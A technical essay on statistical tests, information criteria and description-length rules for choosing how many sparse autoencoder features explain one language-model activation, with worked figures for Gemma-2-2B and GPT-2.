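Because the test relies on the gap between the two largest inner products, two equally important concepts in one activation could each make the other look like chance. If the two largest inner products are 10σ and 4σ, T is 60 and the first feature is highly significant. If they are 10σ and 9.9σ, T is 1 and the p-value is 0.37, even though both are far above anything noise would produce. *Discussion* (2014), a published response to the test, makes the same point about true coefficients of similar size.

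The test also needs σ. In the prostate example, Lockhart and colleagues estimated it from the residual after fitting all 8 predictors. Fitting all 16,384 features to 2304 coordinates would normally leave no residual from which to estimate σ.

### Limiting the share of false features

An analyst who has a p-value for each step still needs a rule for when to stop. *Selective Sequential Model Selection* (2015) explains that stopping at the first p-value above α keeps the chance of including any false feature below α, provided that the p-values are valid. But this rule also ends the search early if one of the first features is weak.

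G'Sell, Wager and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Selection Procedures and False Discovery Rate Control*, instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false features among those selected. Their ForwardStop rule picks the largest k for which

−(1/k) Σ log(1 − p_i) ≤ α, summed over the first k steps.

The quantity −log(1 − p) averages 1 for a false feature, whose p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 for a strong true feature. Its average over the first k steps therefore roughly estimates the share of false features so far.

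In one of the paper's examples, two of ten predictors are real and the p-values begin 0.00, 0.08, 0.34, 0.15 and 0.93. With α = 0.05, the simple rule stops after one predictor. ForwardStop correctly stops after two, where the average is 0.04. With α = 0.2, ForwardStop selects four predictors, two of which are false.

G'Sell and colleagues also tried ForwardStop on drug resistance in HIV. With α = 0.2, it selected 16 mutations associated with resistance to abacavir, and an earlier study supported 15 of them. The simple rule selected only 8.

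A second rule, StrongStop, limits the chance of including any false feature, but its decision depends on the p-values of every later step. It also assumes that all the true features come before the false ones. The proofs for both rules require independent p-values for the false features, which the tests available for overlapping predictors didn't strictly provide.

For one activation, a 10% false discovery rate would mean that a list of 20 features contains about two false ones on average. Whether a feature counts as false depends on the hypothesis being tested, and G'Sell and colleagues distinguish several. One is that adding the feature doesn't improve the best possible fit to the true signal. Another is that the feature isn't part of the true sum, and they know of no general method for testing this along a path of successive additions. In the four-feature example, adding d₃ to an empty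 explanation greatly improves the fit, so even a perfect test of the first hypothesis would accept d₃.

### Knockoffs and random competitors

Another approach compares each real feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the outcome. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score far below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many of those that score far above are irrelevant.

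In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. From 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and selected 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

The paper concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the cutoff when the test lacks power, and a feature with no connection to sentiment may still represent something else. The false discovery guarantee relies on modelling the feature values with a bell curve, which is doubtful for features that are zero on many sentences.

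More importantly, the observations were sentences, so the result concerns which features are associated with sentiment across a dataset, not how many features explain one activation. The method would be hard to apply to a single activation because Enkhbayar's version needs more observations than features. Applying it would also require treating the activation's coordinates as random draws from a common distribution.

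Random predictors, called dummies, are a simpler kind of competitor. *The Terminating-Random Experiments Selector* (Machkour, Muma and Palomar, 2021) adds them to the real predictors, runs a forward selection and stops it early. It repeats this with new dummies and combines the results to control the false discovery rate. *Virtual Dummies* (Koka, Machkour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selection uses only a dummy's projections onto the data and the features already chosen, so the computer never has to store the full dummy vectors. The accompanying software includes a version for OMP.

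An analyst could easily try this on an activation by adding 16,384 random directions to the dictionary, running OMP and stopping when it selects one of them. If only noise with no preferred direction remains, OMP is equally likely to select a real feature or a random direction at each step, so it selects about one false feature on average before the first random direction. Using five times as many random directions would reduce that to about 0.2. The rule doesn't require σ, but it has the same weakness as any comparison with random directions.

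### Holding out coordinates

With cross-validation, the analyst would choose the features and their strengths using, say, 80% of the coordinates, then measure how well the sum predicts the other 20%. After repeating this for different splits, the analyst would use the k with the smallest average error. This doesn't require σ either.

Cross-validation tends to keep too many features, however. G'Sell and colleagues point out that the model with the lowest prediction error is generally larger than one that contains only significant predictors. Sardy, van Cutsem and van de Geer (2026), in *The Pivotal Information Criterion*, note that tuning the lasso by cross-validation often fails to recover the true set. In the simulations by Kallummil and Kalyani, cross-validation produced more false positives than residual ratio thresholding. On a real dataset with 21 observations and four known outliers,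 cross-validation flagged all four outliers and ten other observations.

Coordinates also make poor held-out data. If errors in different coordinates are related, the held-out coordinates aren't really new evidence. And in models where a few coordinates take very large values, the result could depend mostly on which side of the split those coordinates fall on. Lockhart and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which is to select features on half of the observations and run the ordinary test on the other half. This gives valid p-values if the halves are independent, but it has less power to detect weak features.

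### Nulls that researchers have tried on SAEs

No published work seems to have used these tests to decide how many SAE features explain a single activation. But researchers have compared SAE features with several kinds of nulls, which are stand-ins that carry no relevant information.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs at four places in two Pythia models and tested whether features were unusually active on particular next tokens. The null controls were random directions, features with scrambled coordinates, noisy copies of real features, and features that were almost never active. All 16 null evaluations failed the test, as they should. But even the noisy copies retained little of the original association, so these nulls were easy to reject.

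Scrambling could also provide a null for one activation. Permuting every feature's coordinates in the same way would preserve the overlaps between features but break their alignment with the activation. If a few coordinates dominate the activation, though, the scrambled features would mostly miss them, and the real features would outperform them too easily.

Unrelated tokens would give a more realistic null. The analyst could measure how well a feature matches the residuals of many such tokens, then check whether its match with the current residual is unusually strong. For a 5% error rate after correcting for 16,384 features, a match that strong would have to occur in fewer than about 1 in 330,000 background tokens, so the analyst would need at least that many. Some of those tokens would actually contain the feature, which would make the test too strict for common features.

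When a search picks the best of many features, the null distribution has to come from repeating the same search. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this when looking for features that differ between two groups of prompts. The largest difference in average activation was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles of the group labels, the largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

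Passing such a test doesn't establish that the model uses the feature. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, removing a feature specifically harmed prediction of its associated token for 45% of the strongly associated features that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The association was therefore informative, but removing the other 55% caused no such specific harm. Some of those features may still matter in ways the removal test couldn't detect.

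*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that statistics computed only from observed activations and outputs generally can't determine what intervening on a feature will do. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first hardly changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

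## Information criteria and the price of a feature

The tests so far judge one feature at a time. With an information criterion, the analyst instead scores whole explanations and keeps the one with the lowest score:

score = n ln(RSS/n) + c·k

RSS is the squared length of the residual and c is a price per feature. A new feature lowers the score only if its gain exceeds the price:

n ln(RSS before / RSS after) > c.

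When a feature removes a small share of the squared residual, the gain is about n times that share. In Gemma-2-2B, where n = 2304, removing 1% gives a gain of about 23.

If the analyst knows the noise level σ, RSS/σ² replaces the logarithm. Huo and Ni (2007), in *When Do Stepwise Algorithms Meet Subset Selection Criteria?*, note that most well-known criteria then differ only in the penalty per feature. They also prove that finding the set with the lowest score is NP-hard, like finding the best k features. In practice, the analyst scores only the sets that a greedy search or the lasso produces, so no choice of penalty can recover a better set that the search missed. Huo and Ni construct a case with a million candidates in which the best explanation has ten features, but least angle regression, a stepwise relative of the lasso, picks all 999,990 other candidates first.

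### What each price is for

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is designed for good prediction and adds a penalty of 2 for each feature. Mallows's Cp, which is RSS/σ² − n + 2k, has the same penalty. Suppose an analyst fits k features, chosen in advance, to a true sum plus noise. The fit absorbs some of the noise, which lowers the expected RSS by kσ² and moves the reconstruction away from the true sum by an expected squared distance of kσ². RSS therefore understates the prediction error by 2kσ² on average, and the penalty corrects for this.

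The **Bayesian information criterion (BIC)** adds a penalty of ln n for each feature, which is 7.7 for Gemma-2-2B. It approximates a comparison of how probable each explanation is given the data. *Bayesian Model Choice and Information Criteria in Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (Foygel and Drton, 2011) contrasts AIC's goal of prediction with BIC's consistency, meaning that BIC selects the smallest true model once n is large enough. As n grows, the gain in fit from adding a missing true feature grows in proportion, while the chance gain from an irrelevant feature stays about the same size. BIC's slowly rising penalty eventually exceeds the chance gain but stays below the gain from a true feature, whereas a constant penalty of 2 still admits some irrelevant features however large n is.

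Foster and George's risk inflation criterion has a penalty of 2 ln p per feature, or 19.4 for 16,384 features. *Tradeoffs in Constructing and Evaluating Temporal Influence Diagrams* (2013) explains that the name comes from comparing a selection rule's expected error with that of an ideal selection procedure. The penalty depends on p because the analyst has to search p candidates.

Chen and Chen's extended BIC penalizes each feature by ln n + 2γ ln p, where γ is usually between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the penalty per feature for Gemma-2-2B is about 27.

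**The high-dimensional criterion.** In 2011, Ing and Lai proposed a family of penalties for greedy selection with OMP. The penalty per feature is w ln p. In the version modelled on BIC, w = ln n, which makes the penalty about 75 here. After choosing the best step on the path, they drop any feature whose removal doesn't raise the score. This can remove features that were picked early by mistake and that later picks have made redundant.

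### Why AIC and BIC select too many features

If the features are at right angles and σ is known, a penalty of c per feature keeps every feature whose inner product with the activation exceeds σ√c in absolute value. *Identifying important predictors in large data bases* (2020), a handbook chapter on selecting from many candidate predictors, points out that AIC is then equivalent to testing each feature at the 15.7% level. The table applies the same reasoning to an activation of pure noise. The last column is approximate because real features are not all at right angles.

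| Criterion | Price | Value for Gemma-2-2B | Cutoff | Expected false features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, Cp | 2 | 2 | 1.4σ | 2,600 |
| BIC | ln n | 7.7 | 2.8σ | 88 |
| Risk inflation | 2 ln p | 19.4 | 4.4σ | 0.17 |
| Extended BIC, γ = 1 | ln n + 2 ln p | 27 | 5.2σ | 0.003 |

AIC would accept more false features than the activation has coordinates. BIC would accept 88 false features, which is less absurd but still more than most people would want to read.

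The handbook chapter also gives a Bayesian explanation. BIC assigns every set of features the same prior probability, which strongly favours long explanations because there are far more of them. There are 779 times as many sets of 21 features as sets of 20, so the prior probability of using 21 features is 779 times that of using 20, and the most probable size under this prior is 8,192.

Extended BIC with γ = 1 cancels this by giving each size the same total probability. The exact correction for the 21st feature is 2 ln 779, or 13.3. *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (Gohain and Jansson, 2022) gives this exact form, while Foygel and Drton use the simpler 2 ln p, which is 19.4 for every feature. The two versions can select different numbers of features, as they do for Gemma-2-2B.

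### Prices of 2 ln p and above

The risk inflation price is the maximum-correlation cutoff in another form. That rule adds a feature when |d_j · r| > σ√(2 ln p). Squaring both sides gives

(d_j · r)² > 2σ² ln p.

If the new feature is orthogonal to those already chosen, the left side equals the fall in RSS, and dividing by σ² gives the risk inflation condition. If the features overlap, refitting lowers RSS by more than (d_j · r)². For example, if half of the new feature's squared length lies in directions the chosen features cover, RSS falls by 2(d_j · r)². Risk inflation can therefore accept an overlapping feature that the maximum-correlation rule rejects.

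Extended BIC leads to the same number. According to Foygel and Drton, it is consistent under suitable conditions if γ > 1 − 1/(2κ), where p grows like n to the power κ. Substituting κ = ln p / ln n gives a price above

ln n + 2 ln p − ln n = 2 ln p.

A penalty of 2 ln p per feature therefore looks like a minimum for identifying the right features. Even that isn't especially strict, because the chance of including any false feature falls very slowly as the number of candidates, p, grows. By the handbook chapter's estimate, it would take about 10⁵⁰ candidates to bring that chance down to 5%.

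*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) presents a criterion called PASTIS, whose strictness is set explicitly by a significance level α. It is based on the largest gain that many irrelevant candidates would produce by chance. In the units used here, its penalty per feature is 2 ln(p/α), which is 25.4 for Gemma-2-2B at α = 0.05. Extended BIC with γ = 1 has the same penalty as PASTIS with α = 1/√n, or about 2%. Residual ratio thresholding, whose threshold was 1.5% of the squared residual, corresponds to a penalty of about 35.

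Other criteria lower the penalty for each additional feature as the list grows. *Adapting to Unknown Sparsity by controlling the False Discovery Rate* describes several proposals in which the penalty for the j-th feature is roughly 2 ln(p/j). The penalty would be 19.4 for the first feature, 13.4 for the 20th and 10.7 for the 76th. A decreasing penalty makes sense if the analyst wants to limit the share of false features, because one more false feature raises that share less in a list of 76 than in a list of two.

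A penalty can also apply to a group of directions. *Generalized Information Criteria for Structured Sparse Models* (Mendes and Pinto, 2023) uses a penalty proportional to m + ln g for selecting one of g groups, each with m directions. For example, the days of the week might need two directions that only make sense together. The penalty would then include one search term, ln g, for the pair instead of a separate search term for each direction.

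### The prices applied to Gemma-2-2B

In the SoftSAE averages, the first 20 features have an average gain of 210, so every price in the table above allows a substantial explanation.

| Step | Gain per added feature | Criteria whose price is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 38 features | 20.5 | AIC, BIC, risk inflation |
| 38 to 76 | 11.9 | AIC, BIC |
| 76 to 151 | 6.3 | AIC |
| 151 to 302 | 4.4 | AIC |

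Among these rows, extended BIC in its simple form selects 20 features, risk inflation selects 38, BIC selects 76, and AIC is still adding features at 302. Ing and Lai's penalty of 75 per feature would stop the search before it reached 20 features.

These gains are averages over each step, though, and the gain per feature probably falls within a step. Interpolation gives stopping points of about 19 features for extended BIC, 29 for risk inflation and 86 for BIC. The exact form of extended BIC has an average penalty of 20.4 per feature between 20 and 38 features, almost equal to the gain. The penalty 2 ln(p/j), which falls as features are added, averages 11.3 between 38 and 76 features. This is just below the gain, so it selects the same row as BIC.

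The maximum-correlation rule stopped between 38 and 76 features, later than risk inflation does here, even though the penalty per feature is the same. They differ because the earlier calculation fixed σ at its value from the 151-feature row, whereas the logarithmic score in effect uses the current residual as its noise estimate. At 38 features, that makes σ² about 1.5 times as large, so a feature has to remove more of the residual to be worth adding.

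Some of these answers change for other SAEs at the same layer. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports reconstruction errors for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features. Going from 20 to 40 features gains 18.8 per added feature, slightly less than the risk inflation penalty, so risk inflation now selects 20. BIC selects 80, much as before, and the gain per feature still exceeds AIC's penalty at 640.

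The same paper measures how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The increase is 0.344 at 20 features, 0.125 at 80 and 0.031 at 640. Using the risk inflation penalty to decide when to stop therefore makes the reconstruction a good deal less faithful. None of the criteria accounts for this, because their scores depend only on the residual's length.

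*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) estimates that the correct L0 at this layer is about 200 to 250, and every criterion except AIC selects fewer features than that. The estimate concerns training sparsity, so it doesn't directly contradict the criteria, but it is a reason for caution about treating 20 or 38 as the number of concepts the activation contains.

Averages also hide differences between tokens. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) excludes the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. An analyst should calculate the score for each activation separately, because the result could be far from the average.

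### How many coordinates are independent

All the gains above are proportional to n because the score assumes that errors in the 2304 coordinates are independent and Gaussian, with equal variance. If the errors are correlated, the coordinates provide less evidence than n independent ones would. A rough correction is to replace n with an effective number of independent coordinates.

Halving n halves every gain but barely changes the penalties. The risk inflation criterion then selects the 20-feature row instead of the 38-feature row, BIC selects 38 instead of 76, and AIC still selects 302.

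The right effective number is unclear. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimates how many dimensions of this layer affect the model's output. One estimate is 1,990, with a confidence interval from 0 to 4,225, and a separate measure gives a lower bound of about 280. Neither measures the independence of errors, so both are only rough guides. If the effective number were 280, the gain between 20 and 38 features would be only 2.5. Extended BIC, risk inflation and BIC would all stop by about 20 features, and even AIC would select 38.

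This correction does not change the order of the criteria, since a higher penalty per feature can never lead to a longer explanation from the same path. The objection to AIC and BIC also still holds, because their penalties remain too low for a search over 16,384 candidates. However, the actual counts are no longer valid, and quoting "38 features" as a statistical result would be a mistake.

Another problem is that a few coordinates with large errors can dominate RSS. However, the logarithmic score avoids the distortion that Delisle and Tan found in percentages of total variance. A dominant direction that the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly adds almost nothing to the residual at any of these counts, so it hardly affects the ratio of one residual to the next.

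### Whether the dictionary is fixed

The penalties also assume that the analyst fixes the dictionary before seeing the activation. This is reasonable for a finished SAE and a new text, but it isn't true when comparing rows, because each row comes from a different SAE and the penalty doesn't cover the choice between dictionaries. The SAE encoders also didn't refit the strengths as OMP does, so the residuals could be longer than necessary.

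The number of candidate features, p, may be smaller than the dictionary, because some features in a trained dictionary are never active. For one SAE with 16,384 features on the small model Pythia-160m, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports that only 6.8% were active anywhere in the evaluation data. If the analyst searches only those 1,100 or so features, the risk inflation penalty per feature falls from 19.4 to 14. In the Gemma-2-2B TopK SAEs, more than 90% of the features were active, so excluding the inactive ones barely changes the penalty.

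Near-duplicate features have a similar effect. Doubling the dictionary raises the risk inflation penalty for each feature by 1.4, but if the new features are slight variations on the old ones, the analyst isn't searching twice as many distinct candidates.

### Criteria that avoid estimating σ

The logarithmic score doesn't require a value for σ, but it has a serious flaw when p exceeds n. With 2304 suitable features, the analyst can reproduce the activation exactly. RSS is then zero and the score is minus infinity, so a perfect fit gets the best score whatever the fixed penalty per feature. The analyst therefore has to keep k well below n.

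Estimating σ separately from a large fitted model has a similar problem. *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* proposes a criterion meant to overfit less than Cp after a search, but it still overfits if the estimate of σ comes from the largest model. The paper suggests taking σ from a stepwise fit with a strict threshold instead. This probably overestimates the noise, but with too many candidates, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it.

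Gohain and Jansson study the case where n is fixed and the noise becomes very small, in which extended BIC can still add false features. Once it has found all the true features, less noise doesn't shrink the gain from adding a false one, because the ratio of the residuals before and after the addition doesn't depend on the noise level σ.

EBIC-Robust includes an extra penalty of about (k + 2) ln(‖x‖²/RSS), which grows as the fit improves. It provably selects the true model as the noise vanishes or as n grows, under conditions that make the true features identifiable. For the Gemma-2-2B averages, the extra term raises the penalty for each added feature by only about 2 between 20 and 38 features. With 14 to 17% of the variance unexplained, the activation is far from the low-noise case that the criterion was designed for.

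Multiplying the activation by a constant also does not change EBIC-Robust's answer. The answer from an earlier alternative, the extended Fisher information criterion, depends on scale, because multiplying every coordinate by 10 lowers its penalty by 4.6 per feature. This would be a problem for SAEs because researchers routinely rescale activations before training.

Sardy and colleagues take a different approach with their pivotal information criterion. They argue that prices of 2 and ln n are both too small, and they set the penalty by asking what pure noise would produce. For Gaussian errors, one version is the square-root lasso, which minimises

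‖x − Σ z_j d_j‖ + λ Σ |z_j|.

The first term is the unsquared length of the residual. At the solution, |d_j · r| / ‖r‖ is at most λ for every feature left out. σ cancels from this fraction, as it does in residual ratio thresholding.

To choose λ, the analyst generates random noise vectors, records the largest |d_j · w| / ‖w‖ across features for each noise vector w, and takes a high percentile of these maxima. For 16,384 features with roughly independent matches, the 95th percentile is about 0.097. A feature at that cutoff accounts for 0.94% of the squared residual, which corresponds to a price of about 22, between those of risk inflation and extended BIC. The lasso also shrinks the strengths, however, so the selected features could differ.

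Sardy and colleagues found that their criterion selected simpler models than its competitors on six real datasets, with similar predictive performance. The criterion avoids σ but still needs a noise model. Its random vectors have independent coordinates, which real SAE residuals may not have.

### Prediction and identification without a true list

Consistency describes how a criterion behaves as n grows, but n is fixed for a single activation. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, n is 2304, the number of coordinates. More text gives more activations, each with its own set of features, but does not add coordinates to any of them.

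The guarantee also requires that a true sparse explanation exists. Foygel and Drton's proof assumes that the number of true features stays bounded and that each is strong enough to detect. They cite an earlier objection that selecting variables isn't always a well-defined problem, because many coefficients may be close to zero without being exactly zero.

In the earlier example, where the j-th feature had strength 100σ/j, AIC's cutoff keeps the strongest 70 features, BIC's keeps 35, risk inflation's keeps 22, as before, and extended BIC's keeps 19. All the features in the example are real, so none of these counts is the true number of features.

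Fitting a known feature adds about σ² to the expected squared error, while omitting it adds the square of its strength. An analyst who knew which features were present would therefore get the best reconstruction by keeping the 100 that are at least as strong as σ. The risk inflation criterion omits features 23 to 100, which would add about 345σ² to the error if left out but only 78σ² if fitted. But an analyst who doesn't know which features are present can't lower the penalty to recover these without also letting in false ones, potentially thousands at AIC's penalty.

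A penalty of at least 2 ln p per feature seems right if an auditor will read the list as a claim about which concepts are present. A lower penalty may be better for a reconstruction meant to preserve the model's behaviour, as long as nobody treats every feature in it as a finding.

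## Description length and the bits a feature must save

The penalties in the previous section came from several statistical arguments. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Rissanen pioneered, expresses them all in bits. It favours the explanation that lets a sender transmit both the explanation and the data in the fewest bits.

In Shannon's information theory, an ideal code takes −log₂ P bits to send an event with probability P, so an event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Choosing a code therefore means choosing a probability model. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, stress that the model is only a tool, not a claim about where the data came from. That suits activations, whose residuals aren't really noise. But a badly chosen model still makes some explanations look longer than they need to be.

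### Two-part codes

Rissanen's early version of minimum description length (MDL) uses a two-part code. The sender first transmits the explanation, then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the data. For an activation, the first part lists the chosen features and their strengths, and the second part is the residual. Each extra feature lengthens the first part and shortens the second. The best number of features, k, gives the smallest total length and can differ from one activation to the next.

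Ramírez and Sapiro developed such a code for small image patches. It uses log₂ p bits to send the number of features and log₂ C(p, k) bits to identify them, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from p. Each chosen feature also needs one bit for its sign and more bits for its magnitude, which they round to a fixed precision. Large magnitudes take more bits than small ones.

Their code for the residual combines a Gaussian distribution with a heavier-tailed one, because part of the error comes from the dictionary's failure to fit the image rather than from noise. This code needs far fewer bits than a Gaussian code to encode a single huge error, so it could be useful for activations in which a few coordinates dominate.

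An earlier paper, *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010), uses description length to decide when to stop adding features. At each step, its variant of matching pursuit computes the total length with each unused feature added and keeps the feature that shortens the total most. It stops when no feature shortens the total. On ordinary photographs, the resulting code used 4.08 bits per pixel, about half of the 8 bits in the raw images. Ramírez and Sapiro treat this comparison as a sanity check, since a code longer than the raw data provides no compression.

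### The rule for one activation

A simpler code gives a rule that an analyst can work out by hand. SAE strengths are never negative in most designs, so they need no sign bit. Let each strength take B bits and each feature's name, meaning its position in the dictionary, take log₂ p bits. For the residual, use a Gaussian code with variance RSS/n, where RSS is again the residual's squared length. If the sender rounds every coordinate to steps of size s, the residual takes

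(n/2) log₂(2πe · RSS/n) + n log₂(1/s) bits.

Adding a feature changes only RSS, so everything else cancels when the analyst compares the lengths before and after. The feature is worth adding if

(n/2) log₂(RSS_old / RSS_new) > B + log₂ p.

Naming one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits. With B = 7, the precision of an 8-bit number without its sign, describing a feature takes 21 bits in total. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature has to remove about 1.3% of the squared residual to save 21 bits. Residual ratio thresholding, which comes from a quite different argument, required 1.5%.

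The table applies the rule to the SoftSAE averages. The savings are relative to sending the activation using only the constant b and no features.

| L0 | Bits saved on the residual | Bits spent on features | Net saving | Saving per added feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 2,955 | 410 | 2,545 | 152 |
| 38.3 | 3,232 | 804 | 2,428 | 14.8 |
| 75.6 | 3,552 | 1,588 | 1,964 | 8.6 |
| 150.6 | 3,895 | 3,163 | 732 | 4.6 |
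| 302 | 4,373 | 6,342 | −1,969 | 3.2 |

The first 20 features save many times more bits than they take to describe. Between 20 and 38 features, each added feature saves 14.8 bits but takes 21 to describe, so the rule stops adding features before it reaches 38. The explanation with 302 features reconstructs the activation best but takes more bits than it saves.

Fourteen bits per name is slightly too many, because the receiver doesn't need the features in any particular order. Naming a set of 20 takes 219 bits, not 280. With this correction, the average number of bits needed for each feature added between 20 and 38 drops to about 16.1. The rule still gives the 20-feature row, but its code is only 26 bits shorter than the 38-feature code, out of a net saving of about 2,600 bits, so a small change in the assumptions could reverse the choice.

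Dividing the penalties in the previous section by 2 ln 2 converts them to bits. Risk inflation's penalty becomes log₂ p, or 14 bits, which is enough to encode a feature's name but not its strength. BIC's becomes ½ log₂ n, or 5.6 bits, which is enough for only the strength. The ½ log₂ n comes from a result, cited by Ramírez and Sapiro, that the best rounding step for a fitted number is about 1/√n. Extended BIC with γ = 1 has a penalty of 19.6 bits, enough for both, so it is the same rule with B = 5.6. AIC's penalty is 1.4 bits, which is too few to encode either.

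### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought this way of thinking to SAEs. In their version, the sender runs the encoder and transmits the non-zero strengths, and the receiver runs the decoder. The decoder's weights also have to be sent, but only once for the whole dataset. For a dictionary of D features, an approximate upper bound on the description length of one activation is

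DL ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D).

This formula omits the residual. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead set a tolerance ε for the loss, which can be the reconstruction error or the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the activation. They then choose the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet the tolerance, and call it the MDL-SAE.

Leaving out the residual matters a lot when the formula is applied to one activation with a finished dictionary. Every feature then adds the same number of bits, so the shortest description within the tolerance is the one with the fewest features. This is the residual-norm rule, or its equivalent for prediction error, and ε determines k. The formula is more useful for comparing dictionaries, because the log₂ D term penalizes a very wide dictionary that looks good on L0 alone.

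The paper's example uses GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. A published SAE with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65 needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the coordinates directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. Coordinates can be negative, so 8 bits each, for a total of 6,144, would be fairer. The opposite extreme is a "one-hot" dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text, where exactly one entry is active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so D is 50,257 to the power 128, and identifying the active entry takes log₂ D, or about 1,999 bits.

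The October 2024 version of the paper incorrectly gives the length of the one-hot code as 13,993 bits. That is the product of 7 and 1,999, but the formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits.

After the correction, the SAE's code is still the shortest of the three. The one-hot code is 1.4 times as long as the SAE's, down from 10 times, and the dense code is much longer than either.

The comparison is also uneven, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because their SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are lossless. Under the Gaussian residual code above, explaining 93% of the variance saves (768/2) log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits, but encoding the features takes 1,405 bits. So if the receiver needs the whole activation, sending it with this SAE takes roughly as many bits as sending it without features.

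The better objection to the one-hot code is the size of its dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) includes the dictionary in the description length and divides its bits among the tokens that use it. By that paper's formula, a dictionary the size of the Gemma-2-2B one adds about half a bit per token when shared among a billion tokens. The one-hot code's dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ entries, too many to send. Its feature names would just be the texts themselves, since naming a feature would take 1,999 bits, the same as writing out 128 tokens at 15.6 bits each.

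It is still plausible that the best code lies between the dense and one-hot extremes, but the GPT-2 numbers provide little support for this. An experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, provides more support.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities on the images, all with about the same reconstruction error (0.0150). They rounded the strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, leaving about 5 bits per strength, and computed the description lengths. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because the descriptions included many strengths, and their features were dots or small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because specifying which features are active takes more bits, and their features looked like whole digits from the dataset. An SAE in between had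 the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that many digits could share.

That is a nice result, but the judgement about which features were interpretable was informal, and the data were pictures of digits, not a model's activations. The experiment also used description length to choose the training sparsity and dictionary width, so it doesn't test whether description length finds a good k for a single input.

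### Independent additivity

A compressed file is short, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of feature strengths z, then

e(z) ≈ Σ e(z_i).

Explaining several features together is roughly the same as explaining each one separately, so a reader can learn the features one at a time. Otherwise, the reader might have to learn how features interact, and 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs.

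An ordinary SAE has this property because its decoder adds up one vector per feature. A nonlinear decoder might compress better but generally wouldn't have the property. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow features arranged in trees, where a feature such as "bird" can be active only if its parent "animal" is. They allow this because a reader can still understand each tree separately.

The guarantee covers only how the vectors add up, not what the model does with them. Later layers are nonlinear, so the joint effect of two features on the output can differ from the sum of their separate effects. An auditor who reads twenty labels and adds up their meanings is assuming that the effects add up too, which doesn't follow from the decoder alone.

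Independent additivity also means that the sender codes each feature separately, so the description lengths add up. For a feature that is simply on or off and is on with probability q, the average cost is its entropy:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

### When splitting a feature shortens the code

SAEs with larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Splitting can be useful, but it can also produce dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. In the toy case that Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse, splitting always scores better when measured by the number of active features, but only sometimes when measured by description length.

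Suppose concepts A and B are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B. A split dictionary has one feature for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both together, so at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly. The table gives two cases in which A and B each occur 10% of the time.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two features | L0, split | Bits, two features | Bits, split |
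|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 9% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

When A and B are independent, splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the code slightly. When they nearly always occur together, a feature for the pair saves over a third of the bits. The codes with and without splitting are equally long when A and B co-occur about 2.5% of the time, a correlation of only 0.16. Minimizing description length therefore still allows quite a lot of splitting.

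The extra 0.016 bits in the independent case come entirely from coding the features separately, which makes no use of the fact that the three split features are never active together. A joint code would need 0.938 bits for either dictionary.

Arranging features in a tree can also shorten the description while raising L0. If 10% of tokens involve an animal and 3% involve a bird, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.560 bits per token and have an L0 of 0.10. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is on, takes 0.557 bits per token but raises L0 to 0.13.

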